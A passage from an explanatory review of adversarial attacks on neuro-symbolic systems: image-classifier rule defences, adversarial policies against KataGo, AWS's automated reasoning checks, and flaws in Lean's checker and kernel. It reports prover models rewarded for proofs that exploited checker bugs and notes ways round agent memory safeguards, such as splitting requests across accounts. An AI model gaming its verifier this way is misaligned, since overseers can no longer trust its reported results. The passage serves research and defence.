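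Melacci and colleagues also tested neural rejection, which detects attacks without rules by refusing inputs that lie far from the training data. On networks trained without rules, it performed about as well on average as their rule-based check, though the rule-based check rejected more clean images. Using the rules in both training and the check usually gave the best results.

### Training and checking with faulty rules

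Melacci and colleagues also ran an experiment that comes closer to indirect manipulation than the accidental faults in Scallop's programs do. They deliberately corrupted the rules about animals by altering four, adding four false ones, and loosening the conclusions of four others. For example, they changed one rule's conclusion from "zebra" to "zebra or tiger". They then retrained the network with the corrupted rules and attacked it.

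Training with any of the corrupted sets lowered the network's accuracy, and the loosened rules lowered it the most. A reviewer who checked the edited knowledge base for false statements would find none, because loosening a true rule doesn't make it false. For example, if every animal that meets the conditions is a zebra, then every such animal is also "a zebra or a tiger".

Rejection still gave a clear benefit with corrupted rules, because the system adds up the penalties for all the rules and the sound ones partly compensate. It worked better on networks trained without rules than on networks trained with the same corrupted set, probably because a bad rule exposes fewer errors in a network trained to satisfy it. Developers who want to use rules as a check may therefore do better to keep some of them out of training. Melacci and colleagues simulated mistakes by the people who write the rules,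 so an attacker who searched for the most harmful edits could probably do more damage.

### Rules about scenes, signs and streams of events

Some defences use an object's surroundings instead of its other labels. The system that rejected a cat with doors above a railway track, which Müller and colleagues cite in favour of symbolic checks, is LOGICDEF. Yang, Kerce and Fekri (2022), in *LOGICDEF*, described how it builds a graph of the objects in a photograph and their relations, then applies rules such as "something that has an engine is an aeroplane". Each rule has a confidence between 0 and 1, which is the share of cases in which it proved right. The defence changes the classifier's probabilities as follows:

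new probability ∝ old probability × e^(20 × total confidence of the rules that support the label)

The rule about engines has a confidence of 0.94, so it multiplies the probability of "aeroplane" by about 146 million. Once a rule applies, the classifier's own probabilities hardly matter. The classifier's internal features still affect the result, because LOGICDEF considers only the 15 labels whose typical images most resemble the object in those features.

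Yang and colleagues tested rules as a defense for an image classifier, using 26,000 photographs from Visual Genome and 150 possible labels. The attacker placed a patch over up to a fifth of one object. Without an attack or any rules, the classifier was right 36.1 percent of the time, a low figure that partly reflects errors in the collection's labels. Under attack, accuracy was 15.2 percent with adversarial training. With rules, it was 34.9 percent when people had marked the relations between objects and 31.6 percent when another network supplied them.

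Yang and colleagues describe 34.9 percent as 97 percent of the accuracy without an attack. That comparison makes the defence look more effective than it is, because the rules also correct ordinary mistakes. For buildings, accuracy was 63.9 percent without rules or an attack, and 80.4 percent with both. A better baseline would be accuracy with the rules on clean photographs. Without that figure, readers can't tell how much the patch still reduced accuracy.

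The patch was not adaptive. Yang and colleagues gave the system the correct outline of every object and assumed that the attacker would not target the scene graph. An attacker who knew the rules might cover an engine, or put a patch on a neighbouring object to make it look like an engine. Because the rules have so much weight, a single false neighbour could be enough to mislead the system. Many of the rules come from ConceptNet, a public collection of common-sense facts that would help an attacker choose the neighbour. These are hypotheses that could be tested on the same photographs.

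Other designers used rules about signs only during training. In *Trustworthy Vision for Autonomous Vehicles*, Chaghazardi, Fallah and Tamaddoni-Nezhad (2024) used a program to derive rules from examples of traffic signs, then converted them into constraints on a network. In *NeuroShield*, Shafiee Sarvestani, Schmidt and Roohi (2026) wrote rules about the shapes and colours of signs and turned them into training penalties. They tested the result on GTSRB with two attacks that could change each pixel by up to 8 intensity levels. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) moves every pixel once in the direction that raises the loss. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and recalculates the direction each time.

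Shafiee Sarvestani and colleagues report that adding the rules to adversarial training raised accuracy under attack by 18.1 percent with FGSM and 17.35 percent with PGD, compared with adversarial training alone. Accuracy on clean images did not fall. Knowing the rules would probably help an attacker less here than in the other systems, because the rules are used only during training, so an attacker who can compute the network's gradients is attacking the whole defence. But FGSM and PGD are fairly old attacks, and a network can sometimes resist them only because its gradients are misleading. Results against AutoAttack, the stronger set of attacks that Melacci and colleagues included, would be better evidence.

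Corallo and colleagues report that Vilamala and colleagues built a hybrid that recognises events in data streams and resists altered inputs. They point out that in this system, as in NeuroShield, the designers chose the logic and the training procedure for one task and with attacks in mind. The success of these systems doesn't show that an ordinary hybrid, whose rules serve some other purpose, would be equally resistant.

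### The attacks on KataGo

Go programs provide a harder test of the symbolic module, because their rules are complete and their search can examine millions of positions. The strongest open-source program, KataGo, learns much as AlphaZero does and chooses its moves by tree search. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained another program to beat it. The attacking program could only place stones or pass, like any player. It learned as follows:

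1. Wang and colleagues froze a copy of KataGo so that it could not adapt.
2. The attacking program played against this copy and learned only from its own moves, so that it would exploit KataGo instead of imitating it.
3. During its own search, it predicted KataGo's replies by querying KataGo's network.
4. Whenever it won often enough, Wang and colleagues gave it a stronger opponent, either a later version of KataGo or one that searched more.

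The attack was adaptive, although the attacking program could not see KataGo's weights. It first found a weakness in KataGo's network playing without search. It got the network to pass too early, then passed as well, which ended the game while the attacking program was ahead. It won 99.9 percent of games after using 0.13 percent as much computing power as it took to train KataGo.

Wang and colleagues responded by adding a handwritten rule that stops KataGo from passing while passing could still change the result. The attacking program then lost all 1,000 of its games. This is close to an ideal case for a symbolic defence, since the weakness was easy to describe and the rule worked from the exact position on the board. The rule hardly affected KataGo's strength, but it protected only against attacks that exploit passing. When Wang and colleagues repeated the training against the defended version,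 the attacking program found a different weakness.

In the new attack, which they call cyclic, the program lures KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then captures the ring. The program is otherwise a poor player that loses to amateurs. Its win rate against KataGo without the rule about passing depended on how many visits, or simulations, KataGo made before each move:

| KataGo's visits per move | No search | 4,096 | 1 million | 10 million |
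|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker's win rate | 100% | 97.3% | 82% | 72% |

The last two figures come from only 50 games each. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo was already much stronger than the best human players at 4,096 visits. Ten million visits take more than an hour per move, even on high-end consumer hardware.

One of the researchers, an expert player, learned the cyclic attack by studying the program's games. Without a computer's help, he won more than 90 percent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. The trained program also won 6.1 percent of games against Leela Zero and 3.5 percent against ELF OpenGo, two strong programs that it had never played. An attacker may therefore be able to develop an attack on a public system and use it on one whose code is secret.

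### Why searching further did not remove the weakness

In the games it lost, KataGo usually estimated its chance of winning at more than 99 percent until shortly before the capture, often until the move before. A search that stops before the capture therefore averages many estimates that share the same error, so the error remains. The search may also spend little time on the moves that would save the ring if the network rates them as unlikely.

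Searching many more positions adds little depth. If three moves are worth exploring at every turn, looking seven moves ahead takes about 3,300 positions, and looking 14 moves ahead about 7.2 million. Going from 4,096 visits to 10 million would then only double the depth. KataGo searches less evenly than this and follows promising lines further, but the example shows why the attacker still won most games against 2,400 times as much search.

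In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues reported another weakness that search did not reliably correct. KataGo gives its opponent two stones, expecting to capture one back, but a rule against repeating an earlier position makes the recapture illegal. The search applies this rule exactly, and the network receives an input that marks the forbidden moves. This "gift" attack still won 91 percent of games against a December 2023 version of KataGo using 512 visits, when Tseng and colleagues consider 64 visits enough for superhuman play. The attack did worse when KataGo searched much more. The correct rule in the symbolic module did not prevent the losses because the network still misjudged the positions in which the rule mattered.

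### Defences for Go programs

KataGo's developer began to train it against the cyclic attack in December 2022, by starting 0.08 percent of its practice games from positions in which the attack was under way. The original attacking program soon won almost no games. Wang and colleagues then gave it further training against the defended KataGo, and it recovered much of its success. Tseng and colleagues tested later versions of this defence and two others:

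- In nine rounds of attack and defence, they trained KataGo against the latest attacking program, then trained a new attacking program against the result.
- They built a Go program around a vision transformer, a different kind of network, in case the weakness came from the convolutional networks that most Go programs use.

| Defended program | Attack | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
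| KataGo, May 2023 | Cyclic, retrained | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | Cyclic, retrained | 100,000 | 17.5% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Cyclic, retrained again | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Cyclic, with a larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Cyclic, from the last round | 65,536 | 42% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Cyclic, trained separately | 512 | 81% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Cyclic, trained separately | 4,096 | 4% |
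| Vision transformer | Cyclic, retrained | 65,536 | 78% |

The win rates depend on the attacker's effort as well as the defence. By May 2024, KataGo had trained against the cyclic attack more than twice as much as it had a year earlier, yet it lost more often at a similar amount of search because it faced a newly trained attacker. Each defence worked well against the attacks it had trained on. After nine rounds, KataGo beat all the attacking programs from earlier rounds, but small changes in the size and contents of the ring defeated it again. People find these variants about equally easy to defend against.

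The best evidence in favour of planning is that one attack's win rate fell from 81 percent to 4 percent when search increased from 512 visits to 4,096. Training that attack took less than 5 percent of the computing power that went into the defended program. The attack from the last round took 26 percent and still won 42 percent of games at 65,536 visits. Search therefore seems to protect a defended network well against attacks trained with little computing power, but much less well against attacks trained for longer.

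Since the vision transformer had the same weakness, convolutional networks can't be its only cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, because the program never meets an opponent that reasons differently. If so, the weakness comes partly from entanglement in training, because if the network never guides the search towards capturing a ring, the training games contain little evidence that rings are vulnerable. They propose training against more varied opponents, or letting a program keep learning while someone attacks it. Their experiments did not establish the cause. The experiments also date from 2024, so current programs may be harder to beat.

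The Go results don't refute the argument by Müller and colleagues that HyLEAP's planner would limit the damage from a corrupted network, because KataGo has no counterpart to HyLEAP's handwritten lower bound. KataGo's network supplies both the suggested moves and the estimates used to choose between them. The results are more worrying for HyPlan, which searches less when its network is confident, because KataGo was more than 99 percent confident when it was wrong about its rings of stones.

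## Evidence from deployed systems

Evidence from deployed systems comes mainly from language models that work with exact tools, such as a solver that checks answers against a company's rules or a proof checker that verifies a model's proofs. This evidence is less tidy than the experiments on Go programs and traffic signs, because nobody controls the conditions and only failures that someone noticed and chose to report become public.

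### Correct answers to the wrong question

A solver reasons from formulas, so a person or a model has to translate ordinary language first. Take this sentence from an imaginary staff handbook: "Full-time employees and contractors with a year's service may take unpaid leave." Let F stand for full-time, C for contractor, Y for a year's service and L for permission to take leave. The sentence then has two plausible translations:

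- L if and only if (F or C) and Y
- L if and only if F or (C and Y)

If a full-time employee who joined three months ago asks about leave, a solver will answer no with the first formula and yes with the second, and each answer follows correctly from its formula. The formulas give different results only for full-time employees in their first year, so a company could test its system on hundreds of contractors and long-serving staff without noticing that it had installed the wrong formula.

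Measured rates for such mistakes are scarce. AlphaProof's translation model mistranslated 40 percent of a set of Olympiad problems on its first attempt. *DeepSeek-Prover V2* (Jiang, 2025) is a public forum discussion about an AI prover that had solved 49 problems from PutnamBench, a collection of university competition problems written in Lean. George Tsoukalas, who checks results for the benchmark, reported there that 2 of the 49 formal statements, or 4 percent, contained mistakes that made the problems much easier.

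The error rate for the whole collection could be higher or lower. A mistake that makes a problem easier also makes it more likely to be among the solved ones, while a mistake that makes a statement false keeps it out of that group. Joseph Myers, another participant, thought 10 percent would be fairly good for a benchmark whose authors had not also written formal solutions. All these figures concern mathematics, where the wording is usually more exact than in a staff handbook.

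### Commercial checks against formal rules

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, sells a service called Automated Reasoning checks. According to AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts*, a customer's policy contains formal rules and a list of the variables they use. The documentation from AWS describes how an application uses the service:

1. A language model answers the user's question.
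2. The service checks the answer against the policy.
3. If the answer is valid, the user receives it.
4. If the translation is ambiguous, or the rules allow the answer without establishing it, the application asks the user to clarify.
5. After any other finding, the model rewrites its answer using the service's feedback, and the service checks it again.

The last step makes the system entangled in use, though not in training. It also allows a mistranslated policy to turn a correct answer into a wrong one. Suppose the company intended the second formula about leave but installed the first. The model correctly tells the new full-time employee that she may take leave. The service rejects this answer, with feedback that she lacks a year of employment. The model then changes its answer to no, which the service accepts.

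In *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails now supports Automated Reasoning checks (Preview)* (2024), AWS promised "a verifiable proof" that a model's response is accurate. In its current documentation for the service, AWS promises proof that a response is consistent with the customer's policies. The later claim is easier to defend, because a solver can prove that an answer agrees with the formulas it is given but not that those formulas agree with the customer's handbook.

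AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) also gives a figure, "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses". "Up to" makes this a best case, and the figure may not measure how well the service catches wrong responses. Suppose a model gives 900 correct answers and 100 wrong ones, and the service passes 99 percent of the correct ones, or 891. If it also passes one wrong answer, about 0.1 percent of the approved answers are wrong. If it passes 50 wrong answers, 5.3 percent of the approved answers are wrong, though the advertised figure would be the same.

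AWS warns that automated reasoning can't handle ambiguous situations and needs precisely defined rules. Its documentation also states that the checks don't protect against prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in text that a model reads. An answer that follows a planted instruction may still satisfy every rule.

AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows* (2026) introduced two tools for repairing policies. One rewrites variable descriptions to make ambiguous translations rarer. The other works out what changes would make a policy pass the customer's own tests. One hypothesis, based on the announced design, is that someone who slipped a false test into the set might get a false rule into the policy without editing the policy directly, unless a reviewer caught the change.

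### Unfinished proofs that earned a reward

The prover in Jiang's discussion was DeepSeek-Prover-V2, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in April 2025 in two sizes, with 7 billion and 671 billion weights. In the final stage of training, each proof earned a reward of 1 if DeepSeek's checking software passed it and 0 otherwise. Within a day of the release, a forum member noticed that both sample proofs in the appendix of DeepSeek's report relied on a tactic called "apply?", which searches Lean's library for facts that might finish a proof. If none do, the tactic fills the gap with a placeholder, and Lean should warn the user that the proof is incomplete.

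Zhu (2025), in *apply? might suppress other warnings/errors*, worked out why DeepSeek's version of Lean, 4.9.0, gave no warning:

1. The tactic fails and leaves a kind of placeholder that means "Lean has already reported an error here", although Lean has not.
2. The same proof contains a second mistake, which concerns the levels into which Lean sorts its types.
3. Lean prepares an error message about the second mistake, but suppresses it because of the placeholder.
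4. Lean stops processing the theorem, so the proof never reaches the kernel and the theorem never joins the list of proved results.

As a result, Lean reports no error in the file but stores no theorem. A former member of the DeepSeek team told the forum that the previous version's checking software relied on Lean's messages, and that the new version's probably did too. If so, the software would have counted a file with no error message as a successful proof. Lean's kernel was not at fault, and nobody could have used the false theorem in a later proof, because Lean had not stored it.

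The flaw had little effect on the large model's published scores. Forum members rechecked 439 published solutions to miniF2F, a set of 488 competition problems, and found only one incomplete. All 49 Putnam proofs passed a strict check, though the count fell to 47 after Tsoukalas corrected the two faulty statements.

The flaw affected the small model's results more. DeepSeek first reported that the small model had solved 13 Putnam problems that the large model had missed. It presented the small model's frequent use of an obscure function on infinite numbers as a newly discovered skill, but that function causes the second mistake in Zhu's account. DeepSeek later revised the report and acknowledged that the small model had passed several problems because of the flaw. In the revision, DeepSeek says the large model did not show this behaviour, but a forum member pointed out that the large model's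 count of solved problems had dropped by one, in the category of the withdrawn miniF2F proof.

Outsiders have not seen the training records, so the evidence that the trick came from training is circumstantial. Zhu first suspected a coincidence but changed his mind because the small model kept using the function for no apparent mathematical reason.

### Why training finds flaws without an attacker

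Training reinforces whatever the checking software accepts. In each round, DeepSeek's model made 32 attempts at each of 256 problems, for a total of 8,192. If one attempt in 10,000 happens to trigger a flaw in that software, the probability that a round contains at least one such attempt is 1 − 0.9999⁸¹⁹² ≈ 0.56.

DeepSeek's method scores each attempt relative to the others on the same problem. If the flawed proof passes and the other 31 attempts fail, the average reward is 1/32, or about 0.03. The flawed proof is 0.97 above the average and each failure is 0.03 below it, so training makes proofs like the flawed one more likely. The effect is strongest on problems that the model can't otherwise solve, because no valid proofs raise the average.

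In a smaller project, Gittis (2025) reported in *Potential tactic bug* that a prover in training had jumped to 99.83 percent on miniF2F, and that every proof used the same bug. The report's example derives the contradiction 2 < 2 from two claims, 2 < b and b ≤ 2, without specifying b. One tactic proves the first claim as if b were 3, and the next proves the second as if b were 0. Lean then displays no remaining goals, although its kernel rejects the proof. Gittis had rewarded the prover for an empty list of goals instead of for proofs the kernel accepted.

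Errors in translating a problem into formal language create the same incentive. DeepSeek's revised report includes a proof that exploits contradictory assumptions in the formal version of an Olympiad problem. Since anything follows from a contradiction, the proof is valid, and even a perfect kernel would accept it.

### Kernel flaws found with AI in 2026

The kernel was sound in both of the 2025 cases, but in 2026 people working with AI models found flaws in the kernel itself. Patrick Hulin discovered one with the help of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and Lean (2026) released a fix for it on July 22. To exploit the flaw, an attacker had to run a program in the same process as the kernel, and anyone who could do that already had easier ways to cheat.

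Three days later, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture. According to the conjecture, if you keep halving even numbers, and tripling odd ones and adding one, you always reach 1. The disproof relied on a part of a data type that the kernel failed to check. Lean (2026) confirmed that the flaw could be exploited even through comparator, the recommended tool for checking proofs from untrusted sources.

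Leonardo de Moura, Lean's creator, wrote in a postmortem that the file also passed a week-old version of nanoda, an independently written kernel, because of an unrelated bug (quoted in skybrian, *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*). The file was a deliberate demonstration, and according to *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug* (2026), Kumar used it to publicise a company built on a different proof checker.

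In September, Lean (2026) announced repairs for three more routes to a false proof, all reported by Daniel Selsam of OpenAI, who used the company's internal models. The second kernel had mixed success against the flaws of that summer:

| Flaw | How it allowed a false proof | Result with nanoda |
|---|---|---|
| Nested data types (July) | The kernel left one part of a definition unchecked | No such flaw, but an older version accepted Kumar's file through a separate bug |
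| Stored comparisons (September) | Whether two expressions counted as equal depended on earlier comparisons | Rejected the false proofs |
| Unrecognised propositions (September) | The kernel skipped a safeguard when it could not simplify a term | Accepted the false proof |
| Memory counter (September) | A counter overflowed on machines with at least 18 gigabytes of free memory and corrupted stored data | Unaffected |

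The third row shows that independently written programs can share a mistake. Another kernel, lean4lean, probably avoids that mistake but shares the flaw in nested data types, because its developers copied that part of the original design. It is therefore harder for an attacker to fool all three kernels than any two.

Flaws outside the kernel can also mislead users. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a false proof that Lean displayed as correct because of a bug in a function for cutting up text. The security company found the bug while testing a code review method with GPT-5.6.

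### Repairs to the checker and to the training

Lean's developers posted a repair for the nested-type flaw within an hour of the report and added checks that should catch related mistakes. Lean (2026) also describes a public arena where anyone can submit a kernel and compare its verdicts with those of other kernels. Repairs help only the people who install them. A change in Lean 4.13 had already removed the flaw behind DeepSeek's false proofs, but DeepSeek was still using 4.9. Zhu then found a variant of the flaw in the current version, and the developers repaired that too.

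Trainers also need better checks. Rute (2025), in *DeepSeek-Prover V2 TODO List*, noted that the standard tool for rechecking proofs, used alone, would have passed DeepSeek's file because the file contained no theorem to recheck. Asking Lean which axioms the theorem used would have revealed that the theorem did not exist. Another tool, which compares the submission with the intended statement, reported the theorem as missing when Lean's developers ran it on a small reconstruction of the flaw.

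In *A more robust RL pipeline*, GasStationManager (2025) suggested mixing statements known to be false into the training problems. A "proof" of one of these canaries would reveal a flaw in the checker. GasStationManager acknowledged that if trainers discard every model that proves a canary, they may end up with a model that exploits flaws only on other problems. Rute added that a model might not even try to prove an obviously false statement.

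GasStationManager also asked two language models, o3 and Claude Opus 4, to check proofs without access to Lean. Both spotted the gap in DeepSeek's incomplete miniF2F proof but also rejected a valid proof. Newer models may do better. Anyone who used such a model to judge proofs during training would still have to watch for incorrect proofs that persuade it.

### Agents with symbolic memory and tools

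An AI agent is a language model that acts over many steps through software tools, often with a memory that lasts between sessions. *LLM Agentic System Safety Requires Hybrid Alignment* (2026) argues that some safety aims, such as not helping anyone produce weapons, need both the model and these symbolic parts. The memory stores what a user obtained in earlier sessions, but it can't judge which pieces of information are dangerous together. The model can, but only if it has access to that record. The paper proposes training models to look for such records and designing memories to supply them.

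Suppose a dangerous procedure requires three pieces of information, A, B and C, each with many harmless uses, and a user asks for one per session. A model without memory answers all three requests because each looks harmless on its own. A memory with a list of forbidden combinations could block the third, but it would need a model to recognise C when the user described it in unfamiliar words. A system that combines the two can retrieve the earlier requests when C comes up, and the model can refuse.

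The argument holds only if the agent also has to be useful, since a model that refused A, B and C to everyone would meet the aim without any memory. If one request in 10,000 came from someone collecting all three, that model would refuse 9,999 harmless requests for each dangerous one. The proposed coordination would miss a user who split the requests across three accounts, because each account's record would contain a single harmless entry.

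It also creates a new target, because an attacker who deleted A from the record could change the model's decision about C without altering the model, much as false facts in a knowledge graph caused errors in the models that used it. Many of today's agents would not meet the definition of neuro-symbolic used by Mättas and colleagues, but training a model to depend on its memory would couple the model and its memory in training as well as in use.

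### Accidents, demonstrations and attacks

None of these cases is a deliberate attack on a deployed system that tightly couples learning and reasoning. The false proofs from DeepSeek's and Gittis's models arose accidentally during training. Hulin, Kumar and Trail of Bits found or demonstrated flaws and made them public. Lean's developers describe OpenAI's three reports as the result of adversarial testing, but Max, who co-wrote *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*, considers it unclear whether some of the flaws first came to light when a model exploited them in training.

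A thorough search that found no attacks could rule out only frequent or conspicuous ones. If victims notice half of all attacks and publish a tenth of those they notice, each attack has a 5 percent chance of becoming public. The chance that none of 20 attacks becomes public is then 0.95²⁰, or about 36 percent. The true rates are unknown, but there is reason to expect low ones. A corrupted rule can look like an ordinary mistake, and outsiders learned of DeepSeek's problem only because the company published two of the false proofs in its own report.

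Exploits in Lean proofs are probably among the easier ones to detect, because experts examine important proofs in public. Rute (2025) wrote in December that AI-written proofs exploiting quirks of Lean had been rare so far. Max has since bet a colleague, Thomas, $256 that within a year an AI-generated proof will pass comparator and survive at least 48 hours of expert discussion before anyone finds the flaw. Thomas expects more flaws in Lean but thinks experts will catch a false proof sooner, because it has to look normal under every tool they try. For example, if someone writes the faulty data type from Kumar's file as ordinary Lean code, Lean reports an error before the definition reaches the kernel. Experts would seldom examine a company's leave policy or a car's traffic rules that closely.
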